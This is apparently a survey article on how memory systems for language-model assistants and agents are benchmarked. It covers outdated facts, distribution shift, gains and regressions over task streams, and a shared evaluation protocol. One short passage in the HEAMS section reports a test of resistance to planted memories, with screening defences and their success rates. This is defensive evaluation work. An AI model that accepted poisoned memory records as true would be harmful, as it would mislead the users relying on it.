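Suppose a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. An assistant should then stop suggesting bike routes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without saying so. A language model wrote the remarks, and people reviewed and edited the scenarios. The researchers placed each pair of remarks among up to 150,000 tokens of other chats, mostly unrelated sessions from LongMemEval.

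In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the rest, a change in one attribute undermines another, as with the broken leg and the commute. The benchmark probes each scenario in three ways:

- State resolution asks directly whether the old fact still holds ("Does the user still commute by cycling?").
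- Premise resistance takes the old fact for granted ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?").
- Implicit policy adaptation asks for help that depends on the new fact without mentioning it ("Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?").

The next table gives accuracy on the three probes in that order.

| System | Same attribute | Different attribute | Overall |
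|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 92 / 30 / 71% | 69 / 14 / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 35 / 2 / 29% | 9 / 2 / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 30 / 0 / 11% | 9.5 / 0 / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 1 / 23.5% | 21.5 / 0.5 / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17 / 1 / 22% | 3.5 / 0 / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10 / 0 / 19% | 3 / 1 / 3% | 6.0% |
| CUPMem | 91 / 78 / 32% | 89 / 75 / 43% | 68.0% |

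How a question is phrased can greatly affect a model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92% of same-attribute changes when asked directly, but when a question assumed the outdated information, it rejected that premise only 30% of the time. A benchmark with only direct questions would have given it a high score and missed this weakness. Stronger models have come out since and may do much better.

LightMem's failures came mostly from how it used the new evidence. Its search returned that evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but it still answered 56.1% of those questions wrongly. When a new remark arrived, the related old record was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old records for an update. CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, decides whether each related record still holds when a new remark arrives. It uses the same GPT-4o-mini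 as the other memory systems, so its lead comes from the memory design, though the researchers designed it after studying failures on this benchmark.

Some of the required inferences are debatable. In one scenario, a user living in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the system is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives there, but the user could be on vacation. The premise probe has a similar problem, since a request that assumes daily cycling could mean that the leg has healed. A careful assistant might ask whether the user's situation has changed, so a perfect score isn't necessarily the right target.

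### Why the old value still matters

A memory system that overwrites old values can perform well until a question depends on them. Zhang (2026), in *Correct Now, Insufficient Later*, built 24 pairs of event logs that agree on the current answer but differ in their earlier records. A later event, such as the cancellation of the current value, then makes the correct answer depend on those earlier records. When the memory kept only the latest values, a DeepSeek model reading it answered 96 of 96 questions correctly before the event and 32 of 96 after it. When the memory also kept older valid records, the model answered all 96 correctly both times.

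With another model, GLM-5.2, the latest-only memory scored slightly higher before the event (84 against 78) and much lower after it (23 against 82). A benchmark that tests only current values would have ranked the worse memory higher. The logs are small and artificial, so the size of the gap means little outside this test.

Keeping both values reintroduces the problem that Poikarayil and colleagues measured, and MERIT's agents also sometimes picked an old value when retrieval returned it beside the new one. The format of the record seems to matter. Spencer compared storing each version of a fact as a separate link in a graph with writing the fact's history into one piece of text. The system answered 72 of 81 questions correctly with the links and 79 with the text, because the links gave the answering model stale values. Spencer also checked nine other benchmarks and found that none records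 when each fact is true. That information would make questions about the past much easier to write and mark.

### Updates in a longer history

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used the 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts to test an assistant that rewrites a short note after each session and never sees the session again. When given only the sessions that contain evidence, about two per question, GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly from the full text and 77% from a note of at most 300 characters. GPT-4.1-mini answered 82% correctly from the full text and 63% from the note.

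Patel then lengthened the history from about 2 sessions to about 48 for 25 of the questions. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy with the 300-character note fell from 68% to 28%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Allowing a note 24 times as long left accuracy at 28%, because the model gained four correct answers and lost four others. However, 25 questions are too few to rule out a 20-point benefit from longer notes.

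It is also unclear how much of the fall comes from failures to update. The added sessions contained no further changes to the tested facts, and the errors Patel quotes involve facts that had disappeared from the note. When asked how many Korean restaurants the user had tried, the assistant replied that the user had mentioned none, but the answer was four. The test has no matching questions about facts that never changed, so it can't distinguish a failure to update from forgetting, which a 300-character note would cause even if no facts changed.

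### New place names, same questions

The clearest test of distribution shift concerns memory built into the model. BABILong's questions come from bAbI, an older set of short stories in which people move between six places and carry objects. In *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, Das, Ko and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning the same but replaced every place with a new one, changing the office to a library and the kitchen to a cafe, for example.

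With the names changed, a recurrent memory transformer tuned on BABILong correctly answered only 12.4% of the questions that need one fact and 1.6% of those that need two. The stories had no padding, so length was not the cause. Das and colleagues do not report this model's score with the original names, but they report scores before and after the change for larger models tuned on bAbI.

| Model | One fact, old names | One fact, new names | Two facts, old names | Two facts, new names |
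|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory transformer | 97.7% | 44.7% | 97.5% | 0.6% |
| Mamba | 100% | 74.4% | 95% | 34.5% |
| MemReasoner | 100% | 98.6% | 39.5% | 20.7% |

Mamba is another design that carries a compact state forward as it reads, and MemReasoner is the researchers' own design. Guessing among the six new places would give a score of about 17%, so the recurrent memory transformer's 0.6% suggests that it was still naming places from its training. Its high score with the old names came partly from knowing the possible answers. This also limits what can be concluded from BABILong's finding that tuned recurrent memory transformers did best on very long texts.

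Changing the question can lower scores similarly, even when the new question is easier. On a task about tracing the values of variables, a recurrent memory transformer scored 74.6% on the two-step questions it had trained on but 0.8% on one-step questions. But on bAbI, the same type of model trained on two-fact questions answered all the one-fact questions correctly when the stories had no padding.

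Hand-written rules can have the same weakness. For one of Zhang's six types of event log, the rule-based memory that kept older records retained what it needed in all 8 cases. After Zhang renamed the records' identifiers and changed nothing else, it retained what it needed in only 94 of 320 cases. The rules had been using the identifiers to help decide what to keep when space ran out.

### From LoCoMo to LongMemEval and back

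Several teams now train models to manage or use external memory, usually on LoCoMo. In the most controlled comparison of training data, He, Lin and colleagues trained the same answering model on 152 LoCoMo questions, 60 LongMemEval questions, or both, without changing the memory or the training method.

| Training data | F1 on LoCoMo | F1 on LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.141 |
| LoCoMo | 0.123 | 0.147 |
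| LongMemEval | 0.120 | 0.151 |
| Both | 0.131 | 0.155 |

Training on one benchmark raised scores on the other by at most 0.006, but it hardly raised scores on the same benchmark either, so there was little improvement to transfer. The LoCoMo column may contain an error. The paper's scores for each question type, weighted by the number of questions, average 0.131 for training on LoCoMo alone and 0.120 for training on both, which would reverse their order.

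Papers on larger training efforts report more transfer. The system in *Memory-R2* (2026) outperformed its untrained base model on LongMemEval and two other benchmarks without further training. The system in *Mem-T* (2026), trained on LoCoMo, beat its competitors by an average of 6.45 points on LongMemEval and two question sets about documents and stories. But Chen and colleagues found that Mem-T did poorly on some records of agents at work, so transfer to another set of reading questions is weak evidence of transfer to another kind of history.

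A system can also still perform well after such a change. *AMA-Bench* (2026) reports that AMA-Agent, which was designed for records of agents at work, scored 76.2% on LoCoMo's dialogues, ahead of HippoRAG at 72.1% and Mem0 at 63.5%.

### How tuning on a public benchmark hides the weakness

Developers try different settings and keep those that raise the benchmark score. Some of these changes improve the memory, and others only suit the benchmark, such as reading 40 messages at a time because LoCoMo's sessions happen to fit within that limit. The score alone doesn't show which kind of change raised it.

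Holding out some questions for testing gives only limited protection against overfitting to a benchmark. *Uni-Mem* (2026) splits LoCoMo into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 2:1:7. The test conversations are new to the system, but they come from the same generator and have the same format and question types. The split can therefore show whether a system has memorized answers, but not whether it has adapted to patterns specific to LoCoMo. For this reason, *Uni-Mem* also tests on LongMemEval.

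*PSD* (2026) shows how such a second test can reveal a decline that the first one misses. Its developers trained models in stages to build memories, using only LoCoMo. The last stage raised scores on LoCoMo but lowered them at every model size on 100 LongMemEval questions. The LongMemEval scores were still well above those of untrained models. The developers suspect that the last stage fitted the models to the structure of LoCoMo's conversations.

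The gap can be very large. Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to keep facts current in simple generated histories, and its average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. Its accuracy on the LongMemEval questions rose from 9.0% to 16.7%, or from 7 correct answers to 13. Some of the improvement transferred, but the training score gave almost no indication of how much.

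### How to test for distribution shift

In a sound test, the developers first declare what they tuned on, including any training data and the data they used to choose prompts and retrieval settings. They then freeze the system and run it on new questions from the same source and on a different distribution that they named in advance. If they adjust anything after seeing the results, the new distribution becomes tuning data too.

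The declaration should also specify what changes. Das and colleagues changed only the place names, so the cause of the drop is clear. LoCoMo and LongMemEval differ in length, speakers, style and question types, so a drop between them has many possible causes. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a study of agents that learn from mistakes, varies the next task in four separate ways. The agent may get a new request in a familiar environment, work in an unfamiliar environment, meet an old error in a new form, or get a similar-looking request for which the correction it learned is wrong. The last case is especially useful because it penalizes a system for applying a memory where it doesn't belong.

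The result should be the drop in accuracy, reported beside a control with no memory. Let A be accuracy with memory and N accuracy without it:

drop in accuracy = A(old) − A(new)

drop in the benefit of memory = [A(old) − N(old)] − [A(new) − N(new)]

Suppose a system scores 80% on the old distribution and 65% on the new one, while the same model without memory scores 10% and 35%. Accuracy drops by 15 points, but the benefit of memory drops by 40, from 70 points to 30. The new questions are easier to guess, which hides most of the loss. If the benefit falls below zero, as it did in the reversal test, users would be better off with the memory switched off.

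The new questions may require memory just as much as the old ones but be harder for every system, so the developers should also run an untuned version on both distributions as a control. If its score drops as much as the tuned version's, the tuning probably did not cause the drop.

### Shifts that remain untested

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) examines what happens when one model reuses a memory that another has built, so a change of answering model is no longer untested. Other gaps remain. Chao and colleagues leave to future work chains of changes, such as a new job that leads to a move and then to a new school for a child. Poikarayil and colleagues tested facts with at most two versions, but a user's job or address can change many times.

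The transfer tests between LoCoMo and LongMemEval also start with an empty memory store on the new benchmark. They measure whether a trained skill carries over, but not what happens when an assistant that has stored a year of family chat starts handling the same person's work. No published test appears to follow real users as their questions gradually change. Nor does any commercial memory company, such as Mem0 or Zep, appear to have published a test in which it declares its tuning data, freezes its product and reports how much performance drops on new data.

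## Does memory make a system better over long use?

A system that handles changed facts and new tasks maintains its performance, but users may also hope for long-term adaptation, where the assistant improves the longer they use it.

Testing whether memory makes a system better requires giving it a new task where past experience should help. Suppose a user complains that a hotel the assistant booked was too far from the station. Asking the assistant what was wrong with the hotel tests only recall. To test adaptation, the user has to request another trip, so that we can see whether the assistant now picks a hotel near the station. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction between recalling the solutions to one quadratic equation and reusing the formula on a new one.

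### A stream of tasks, with and without memory

A test of adaptation presents tasks as a stream, one at a time. After each task, the system receives feedback, such as whether its answer was right, and updates its memory. In the control, the same model works through the same tasks, but the tester wipes the memory before each one. The gain from memory at position t in the stream is:

gain(t) = accuracy with kept memory at t − accuracy with wiped memory at t

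A single answer is either right or wrong, so these accuracies must be averages over neighboring tasks or repeated runs. The next table gives invented results for two streams of 300 tasks.

| | Tasks 1–100 | Tasks 101–200 | Tasks 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A, memory kept | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Stream A, memory wiped | 48% | 57% | 66% |
| Stream A, gain | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| Stream B, memory kept | 50% | 50% | 50% |
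| Stream B, memory wiped | 48% | 40% | 32% |
| Stream B, gain | 2 points | 10 points | 18 points |

In stream A, accuracy rises by 20 points, but 18 of those come from tasks getting easier. In stream B, the system learns a lot, but accuracy stays constant because the tasks get harder and memory offsets the added difficulty. If the gain from memory were positive but stayed constant over a stream, that would mean a few early experiences help and later ones add nothing.

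### StreamBench and LifelongAgentBench

*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) turns seven existing datasets into streams of 750 to 2,147 tasks, with right-or-wrong feedback after each answer. Its simplest successful method stores only the answers marked right and, for each new task, shows the model up to 16 of the most similar ones. The table gives results for GPT-4o on five of the datasets. In the "fixed examples" column, the model saw the same number of worked examples, but the same ones every time.

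| Task | No memory | Fixed examples | Memory of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 70.6% | 83.5% | 92.0% |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 34.4% | 36.3% | 42.6% |
| Python programming | 54.9% | 52.3% | 59.4% |
| Tool use | 72.4% | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Questions about several documents | 65.5% | 66.9% | 67.0% |

Memory improved scores on every dataset, but some of the gain did not depend on the memory growing. On medical diagnosis, fixed examples account for about 13 of the 21 points gained. The scores are averages over the whole stream, including early tasks when the memory was nearly empty, so they understate the gain by the end.

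*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 queries to a graph of facts. Before each task, the agent saw a set number of its most recent successful attempts.

| Model and tasks | None shown | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, database | 19% | 41% | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, operating system | 43% | 46% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
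| Llama-3.1-70B, database | 81% | 83% | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, database | 82% | 77% | 71% | 72% | 74% |

The smallest model gained the most, and nearly all of its gain on database tasks came from the first four attempts. It may have been learning the expected answer format as much as anything about databases, since a Qwen model of similar size scored 74% without being shown any attempts. Qwen2.5-32B did worse with every amount of experience than with none. The results are also noisy. The paper reports both 75% and 61% for what appears to be the same setting, Llama-3.1-8B with 16 attempts.

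### MemoryBench and Evo-Memory

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) separates the tasks a system learns from and those it is tested on. It draws samples from 11 datasets, including legal, academic and creative-writing tasks, and uses four-fifths for training and one-fifth for testing. On the training tasks, a language model plays the user and comments on the system's answers or clicks "like" or "copy". The system then attempts the test tasks with logs of these interactions in memory.

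Systems with memory mostly did better than the model alone, except on tasks with short inputs and long outputs, where the model alone did best. None of the three dedicated memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) consistently beat plain retrieval over the same logs. Ai and colleagues suggest that these systems store feedback as if it were facts about the world, and so fail to capture what it implies about how to do the next task. On LoCoMo alone, the memory systems did beat retrieval with BM25, but that advantage did not carry over to other kinds of task. The memory also held background documents for the tasks, so a lead over the model alone may not come entirely from feedback.

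Evo-Memory uses ten datasets and reports correctness after each task. Some datasets consist of single questions, such as contest mathematics, while others contain tasks that take many steps, such as household chores in a text simulation. The researchers also tested two methods of their own. ExpRAG retrieves similar past tasks, and ReMem also lets the model reason and reorganize its memory before acting. The table gives average scores with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

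| Method | Single questions | Multi-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54% | 24% |
| ReAct (reasoning between actions, no stored procedures) | 54% | 57% |
| Mem0 | 55% | 50% |
| ExpRAG | 59% | 63% |
| ReMem | 58% | 78% |

ReMem's 54-point lead over the baseline on multi-step tasks overstates the effect of memory, because ReAct gets 33 of those points by reasoning between actions. The remaining 21 points are a better estimate, though the main results don't include a version of ReMem with its memory wiped. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, every method scored below the baseline on BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in a grid world. *HEAMS* (2026), a later comparison of memory systems, uses only Evo-Memory's single-question tasks, where the gains were small.

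Adaptation can also save work without raising accuracy. ReMem cut the average length of a household task from 22.6 steps to 11.5, so a test should report savings in steps or cost alongside accuracy.

### StreamMemBench: one correction, then a similar task

*StreamMemBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts from week-long recordings that six people made with wearable cameras. The system reads descriptions and transcripts of the recordings in order, then gets a request that depends on something it observed. A simulated user confirms or corrects the answer, and the system later gets a different request that depends on the same observation.

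Across eight memory systems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success was on average 18.7 points higher on the second request than on the first. To find out why, the researchers ran 160 cases twice from the same state of memory, once with the first exchange saved and once without. Success on the first request was 23.1%. On the second, it was 27.5% without the saved exchange and 40.6% with it. Remembering the exchange therefore accounted for 13.1 points of the 17.5-point rise in these cases.

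This is the clearest control in any of these tests. It measures something close to recall, though an assistant that repeats fewer mistakes after correction is still useful. When the simulated user corrects an answer, the correction states the missing fact, so the system can succeed on the second request by remembering it. Saving the exchange added 15.4 points after a correction and only 5.4 after a confirmation, which fits that explanation.

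### MemDev-Bench: gains and regressions in real repositories

An average gain can hide tasks on which memory hurt performance. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports gains and regressions separately. It pairs each final programming task with earlier tasks from the same public code repository, and engineers checked how much each earlier task should help. A coding agent (Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash) works through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system takes notes. The researchers then freeze the memory and give the agent the final task three times.

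They first ran the agent without memory three times on 344 tasks. The hard tasks in the table are the 133 it failed at least twice, and the easy tasks are 50 of the 211 it solved at least twice. These results are for the longest histories, with 13 to 35 earlier tasks. Success with memory equals success without it, plus gains, minus regressions.

| Memory | Hard tasks solved | Gains | Regressions | Easy tasks solved | Gains | Regressions |
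|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | | | 94.0% | | |
| Claude-Mem | 42.6% | 12.1 | 4.8 | 96.7% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| A-Mem | 41.6% | 13.2 | 6.9 | 93.3% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Mem0 | 41.1% | 11.9 | 6.1 | 91.3% | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Supermemory | 39.3% | 11.2 | 7.2 | 91.3% | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| MemOS | 35.3% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 94.0% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Full record of earlier work | 39.6% | 11.8 | 7.5 | 90.0% | 2.7 | 6.7 |

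All five memory systems produced similar gains on the hard tasks. They differed more in their regressions, which canceled the whole gain for MemOS. Easy tasks outnumber hard ones in the full set, so small losses on them matter. If the two groups are weighted by their original sizes, the share of tasks solved would be about 4.5 points higher with Claude-Mem than without memory, and almost unchanged with Supermemory. These estimates are rough because 2.7 points on the easy tasks is little more than one task in 50.

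Some of the gains and regressions are due to chance. The agent without memory had failed each hard task at least twice, yet it solved 35.3% of them in new runs, so its results vary a lot from run to run. Comparing two sets of its own runs would also show some "gains" and "regressions". The difference between the two columns is more reliable than either one.

With the full record of its earlier work, the agent also took about 34% fewer steps than with no memory, though it read about five times as many tokens on the hard tasks.

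### What else can change the gain

Task order matters because it decides what is in memory when each task arrives. Wei and colleagues ran the household and science-experiment tasks in two orders with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ExpRAG completed 57% when the easy tasks came first and 69% when the hard tasks came first. They infer that the system learns more from successes on hard tasks, which is plausible, but one run in each order is weak support. Averaging over several random orders gives a fairer estimate. When Wu and colleagues did this with five orders of the StreamBench tasks, the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same.

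Memory looks better when a benchmark's tasks are similar. Across Evo-Memory's datasets, ReMem's gain over a simpler history method correlated with how similar the tasks in a dataset were (0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet). There are only about ten datasets, so the weaker correlation could be due to chance. If the next task is nearly a copy of an earlier one, retrieving the old solution is enough, so a high gain is weak evidence that the system can generalize. But a stream of unrelated tasks would not be a fairer test, because most people's work is repetitive.

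The quality of feedback also limits what a system can learn. In StreamBench, three older models averaged 70.6% on medical diagnosis when the memory held only right answers. When it also held wrong answers, labeled as wrong, they averaged 54.0%, hardly better than the 52.9% without memory. Evo-Memory's results were more mixed. On household tasks, storing failures lowered ExpRAG's success rate from 59% to 25% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but made almost no difference with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

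In most of these tests, the feedback is reliable because it comes from a program or a model with the answer key. Real users often say nothing, or click "like" on a wrong answer.

Memory has less room to improve the score of a strong model. An agent that already solves 94% of its tasks can gain at most 6 points, and leaked solutions can shrink that margin further. With unrestricted web access, the agent in MemDev-Bench often found the published fixes online and solved 93.3% of the 344 tasks without memory. After Chen and colleagues blocked those sources, it solved 73.2%.

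One way to account for how much room a system had to improve is to divide the gain by the share of tasks the control got wrong. In StreamBench, memory removed about 73% of GPT-4o's errors on medical diagnosis but only 4% on questions about several documents. Both tasks left about 30 points or more to gain, so lack of room does not explain the difference. The 49 possible diagnoses recur throughout the stream, whereas each document question comes with its own documents.

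### Lessons applied to the wrong task

A correct lesson from one task can still cause mistakes on the next. MemDev-Bench examines failures on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three new runs without memory, and reports 115 failed attempts in which memory had visibly shaped the mistake. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, sometimes after finding the right file. Adding unrelated tasks to the history left the average gain almost unchanged but slightly raised average regressions, from 7.1 to 8.0 points on hard tasks and from 2.5 to 3.7 on easy ones.

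The look-alike requests in *COUNTERMEM* test for this kind of harm directly. Suppose an agent has learned to replace ">" with "≥" in a database query for people aged at least 18. If the next request is for people strictly over 18, the same correction is wrong. On such requests, the rate of harmful use was 27.6% for ReasoningBank, an existing method, and 11.8% for the paper's own system, which stores the conditions under which each correction applies. Without those conditions, the system's rate rose to 34.2%.

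More experience can also make a memory less useful. The same study tested both systems after 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 earlier tasks. ReasoningBank's score on new tasks rose and then fell. A test at a single point could have measured the score at its peak or after the decline.

### How long is "long"?

Most of these tests measure length in tasks, and an agent can get through hundreds of tasks without any real time passing between them.

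| Benchmark | Experience before the last scored task | Control |
|---|---|---|
| StreamBench | Up to 750 to 2,147 tasks | Same model without memory |
| LifelongAgentBench | Up to 396 to 500 tasks, at most 64 shown at once | No earlier attempts shown |
| MemoryBench | Training tasks sampled from 11 datasets | Same model without memory |
| Evo-Memory | One dataset at a time | Baseline without stored experience |
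| StreamMemBench | Up to seven days of recordings and one earlier request | Same request with the earlier exchange not saved |
| MemDev-Bench | 3 to 35 earlier tasks | Same agent without memory |

MemDev-Bench's earlier tasks can date from years before the final one, but the agent works through them in one continuous run. StreamMemBench covers a real week but includes only one earlier exchange with the user. None of these tests follows the same person's requests for months. Some benchmarks use longer histories of facts, but they test recall.

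MemUse's four-month diary study, which averaged about 47 sessions per person, shows that researchers can collect such data. A deployment like this could show whether people repeat themselves less, whether the system still follows corrections weeks later, and whether outdated advice builds up. It would also need a control, because users learn things over four months too, such as how to phrase a request, so rising satisfaction wouldn't prove that the memory had improved. Researchers could switch memory off for a random share of consenting users, or generate each reply both with and without memory and have people rate the two blind. The second design needs fewer resources, but it doesn't measure how a better reply changes the rest of the conversation.

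### Two readings of a weak gain

If memory adds little, the memory may be poor, or the tasks may not need it. Running several designs on the same tasks helps tell these apart. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, compared nine designs, including their own, with an empty memory. With GPT-4.1-mini in one agent framework, success on household tasks was 43.3% with an empty memory and between 32.8% and 67.9% with the nine designs. One design did harm while others helped a lot, so some of the designs must be poor. On trivia questions, the empty memory scored 69.5%, and the designs scored between 66.5% and 71.5%. Experience of earlier trivia questions probably helps little, because a new question is usually about a different fact.

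When every memory design gains little, comparing them can't show whether the designs are poor or earlier experience doesn't help the model with the task. The tester can then choose the most useful earlier experience by hand and give it to the model directly. If accuracy rises, the experience was useful and the memory systems failed to supply it. If it doesn't, either the task doesn't need the experience or the model can't apply it.

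MemDev-Bench comes close to this test. When the history held only tasks that engineers had judged relevant, the five memory systems solved 39.9% of the hard tasks on average, against 35.3% without memory. Agents given the full record of those tasks did no better, with gains of 12.2 points and regressions of 8.4, so poor note-taking can't fully explain why the improvement was small. The engineers thought many of the earlier tasks offered direct help, so the agent's trouble applying old solutions is probably a large part of the reason. A stronger model might gain more from the same history, or it might solve the tasks without any history.

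## What would a shared protocol have to measure?

Each experiment so far controls some conditions and leaves others to whoever runs it, so even careful results are hard to combine. A shared protocol would set the same conditions in advance for every developer. Earlier in 2026, Du wrote that the field had no such standard and called for a common leaderboard like GLUE, an older benchmark that ranked models on the same language-understanding tasks.

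The fullest attempt since then is *HEAMS*, short for Holistic Evaluation of Agent Memory Systems. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, published it in November 2026 with funding from Mozilla. They treat every memory system as a component with four operations:

- retain: take in new information
- recall: return information relevant to a question
- delete: remove or hide chosen information
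- consolidate: merge and reorganize stored records

A small program called an adapter translates each product's functions into these four. Each benchmark uses the same agent, questions, instructions and judge for every memory system. Five of the ten benchmarks test performance, four test privacy and the user's control over stored information, and one tests resistance to planted memories. The researchers publish the scores side by side, with no total.

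### Results under one set of conditions

The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and each search requested ten records. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM, 100,000 tokens | BEAM, 1 million tokens | STALE | Evo-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.7 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 80.4 |
| In-context | 93.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 29.9 | 69.8 | 81.8 |
| Mem0 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
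| Letta | 74.2 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 45.9 | 36.4 | 81.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 80.7 |
| MilaMem | 81.6 | 73.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 80.9 |

No system led on every test. In-context memory, which keeps the most recent text word for word up to a fixed limit, came first on LoCoMo but last among the memory systems on the longest BEAM conversations. In those conversations, the agent read about 122,000 tokens per question, or roughly an eighth of the conversation. The drop to 30% therefore shows the effect of keeping only recent text. It doesn't show how models that can take in the full million tokens would perform.

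On Evo-Memory, no system beat the control without memory by more than 1.33 points, or 11 tasks out of 828. Memory had little room to help because 600 of the tasks were function-calling exercises, and the agent solved 91% of those without memory.

For planted memories, the researchers tested only MilaMem, their own prototype. It resisted 40.0% of 360 attacks by default. This rose to 85.0% when a language model screened records before storage, 82.2% when it screened them before the agent saw them, and 88.6% when it did both. The gain is probably real, but the researchers wrote the screening rules with examples from the same benchmark, so the rules may do worse on new attacks. The test also contained no harmless memories, so it didn't measure how much true information the screening would remove. In a separate test of rules about what a system may store, a similar screen dropped 15.5% of the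 facts the rules permitted.

The privacy results show why a total score would mislead. In one test, the agent writes a message using stored personal information, some of which it should not share. Without memory, 33.2% of its messages were both helpful and free of leaks. Without screening, the five memory systems reached at most 30.9%, because they leaked so often. A total score that gave this test enough weight would rank the agent without memory first.

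### How far the HEAMS scores carry

The researchers ran each configuration once and did not check their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human judgments. They developed MilaMem using some of the same benchmarks. They warn that their scores are not comparable with published ones because they changed the instructions and scoring. In STALE, for instance, their agent keeps its conversation history across the three questions about each scenario, while the original test asks them separately. The direct question about whether an old fact still holds may therefore prepare the agent for the question that assumes it does.

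Comparing HEAMS with *Memory Tax* shows how much such choices matter. *Memory Tax* reports 84% accuracy on 100 questions when GPT-5.6 Luna was given the full LongMemEval-S history. HEAMS reports 51% for in-context memory with the same model and the same type of history. *Memory Tax* used the model's low reasoning setting, while HEAMS turned reasoning off. The judges and instructions also differed, and the HEAMS limit may have cut off some of the longest histories. Whatever the causes, giving the model the history beat several memory systems in *Memory Tax* but lost to all of them in HEAMS.

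A common framework can make the systems tested within it comparable with one another. To make their scores comparable with results from elsewhere, other researchers would have to use the same settings, including easily overlooked ones such as the reasoning level.

### Should every system use the same interface?

The argument for a common interface is that it lets evaluators test the memory separately from the agent that uses it. Many products come with their own agent, which decides when to search and what to do with the results, so a score for the whole product reflects both the agent and the memory.

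However, the interface may disable the features that make a product work. Letta keeps an editable block of notes permanently in the model's instructions, which the four HEAMS operations cannot express. A developer using Mem0 directly can delete a record by its ID, but the HEAMS adapter doesn't offer that function, and Mem0 failed all 100 deletion requests. The researchers acknowledge both problems and say that their results describe each system as used through its adapter.

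*Harness the Memory* deals with the same problem by leaving products out of its main experiment, which compares eleven ways of storing memory under identical conditions. The three best-known products, Mem0, Zep and MemGPT, appear only in a side analysis of costs, because their defining features are policies for managing memory, which the experiment holds constant. Two of the eleven methods only approximate the systems they represent. One of these replaces a specially trained controller with an ordinary language model. The experiment compares storage methods cleanly, but a buyer can't use it to choose among the three products.

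Control can also fail by accident. In *Total Recall at What Cost?*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) set the language model for each run of three memory systems. One of them, Hindsight, ran its writing step on a separate server whose settings file overrode their choice, so the same model wrote its memories in every run. They noticed this and excluded Hindsight from comparisons between models.

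I doubt one test would settle both disputes, because researchers and buyers have different questions. A protocol could run each product twice, once through the common interface and once as its developer recommends, with the same limits on history, answering model and tokens. The gap between the two scores would show how much the common interface lowers the product's performance. Letting developers approve their product's configuration before the test would also have prevented much of the argument between Mem0 and Zep.

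### What to hold equal and what to write down

Lin and colleagues propose a list of test conditions to hold fixed, which they call a comparison contract. Most of these researchers work at MemTensor, which develops memory systems, but the list favors no particular design.

| Component | What the researchers have to settle |
|---|---|
| Information and its order | What the memory system knows when it writes, and whether it has seen the question |
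| Stored state and other information | Which sources the answer may draw on |
| Access | What the system may reread, refresh, rewrite or ask the user |
| Decisions and computation | What the answering model and its tools can do |
| Demand | Which future questions and tasks count |
| Loss | How bad a wrong answer, a delay or a failed reply is |
| Resources | What the test charges for, at which stage and in which units |
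| Measurement | Which labels people have verified, and which remain doubtful |

Suppose a history contains eight unrelated yes-or-no facts, and the question will be about one of them. A system that writes its memory before seeing the question must store eight bits to be sure of answering correctly. A system that sees the question first and can reread the history needs to store only one. Comparing their store sizes would be meaningless, even if both answered every question correctly.

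Lin and colleagues applied the contract in an experiment with five information conditions. A language model wrote a short summary of each history, which they call a ledger, without seeing the questions. Two answering models then received the same ledgers and search results. These are the answering models' scores on LongMemEval-S.

| Information given | DeepSeek Flash | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
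| Nothing | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Ledger | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| Search results | 41.0% | 41.8% |
| Ledger and search results | 59.8% | 64.2% |
| Full history | 66.8% | 66.2% |

Adding search results to the ledger raised accuracy by about 20 points for both models, so the search results and the ledger each contained information that the other lacked. Testing only one of them would not have shown this.

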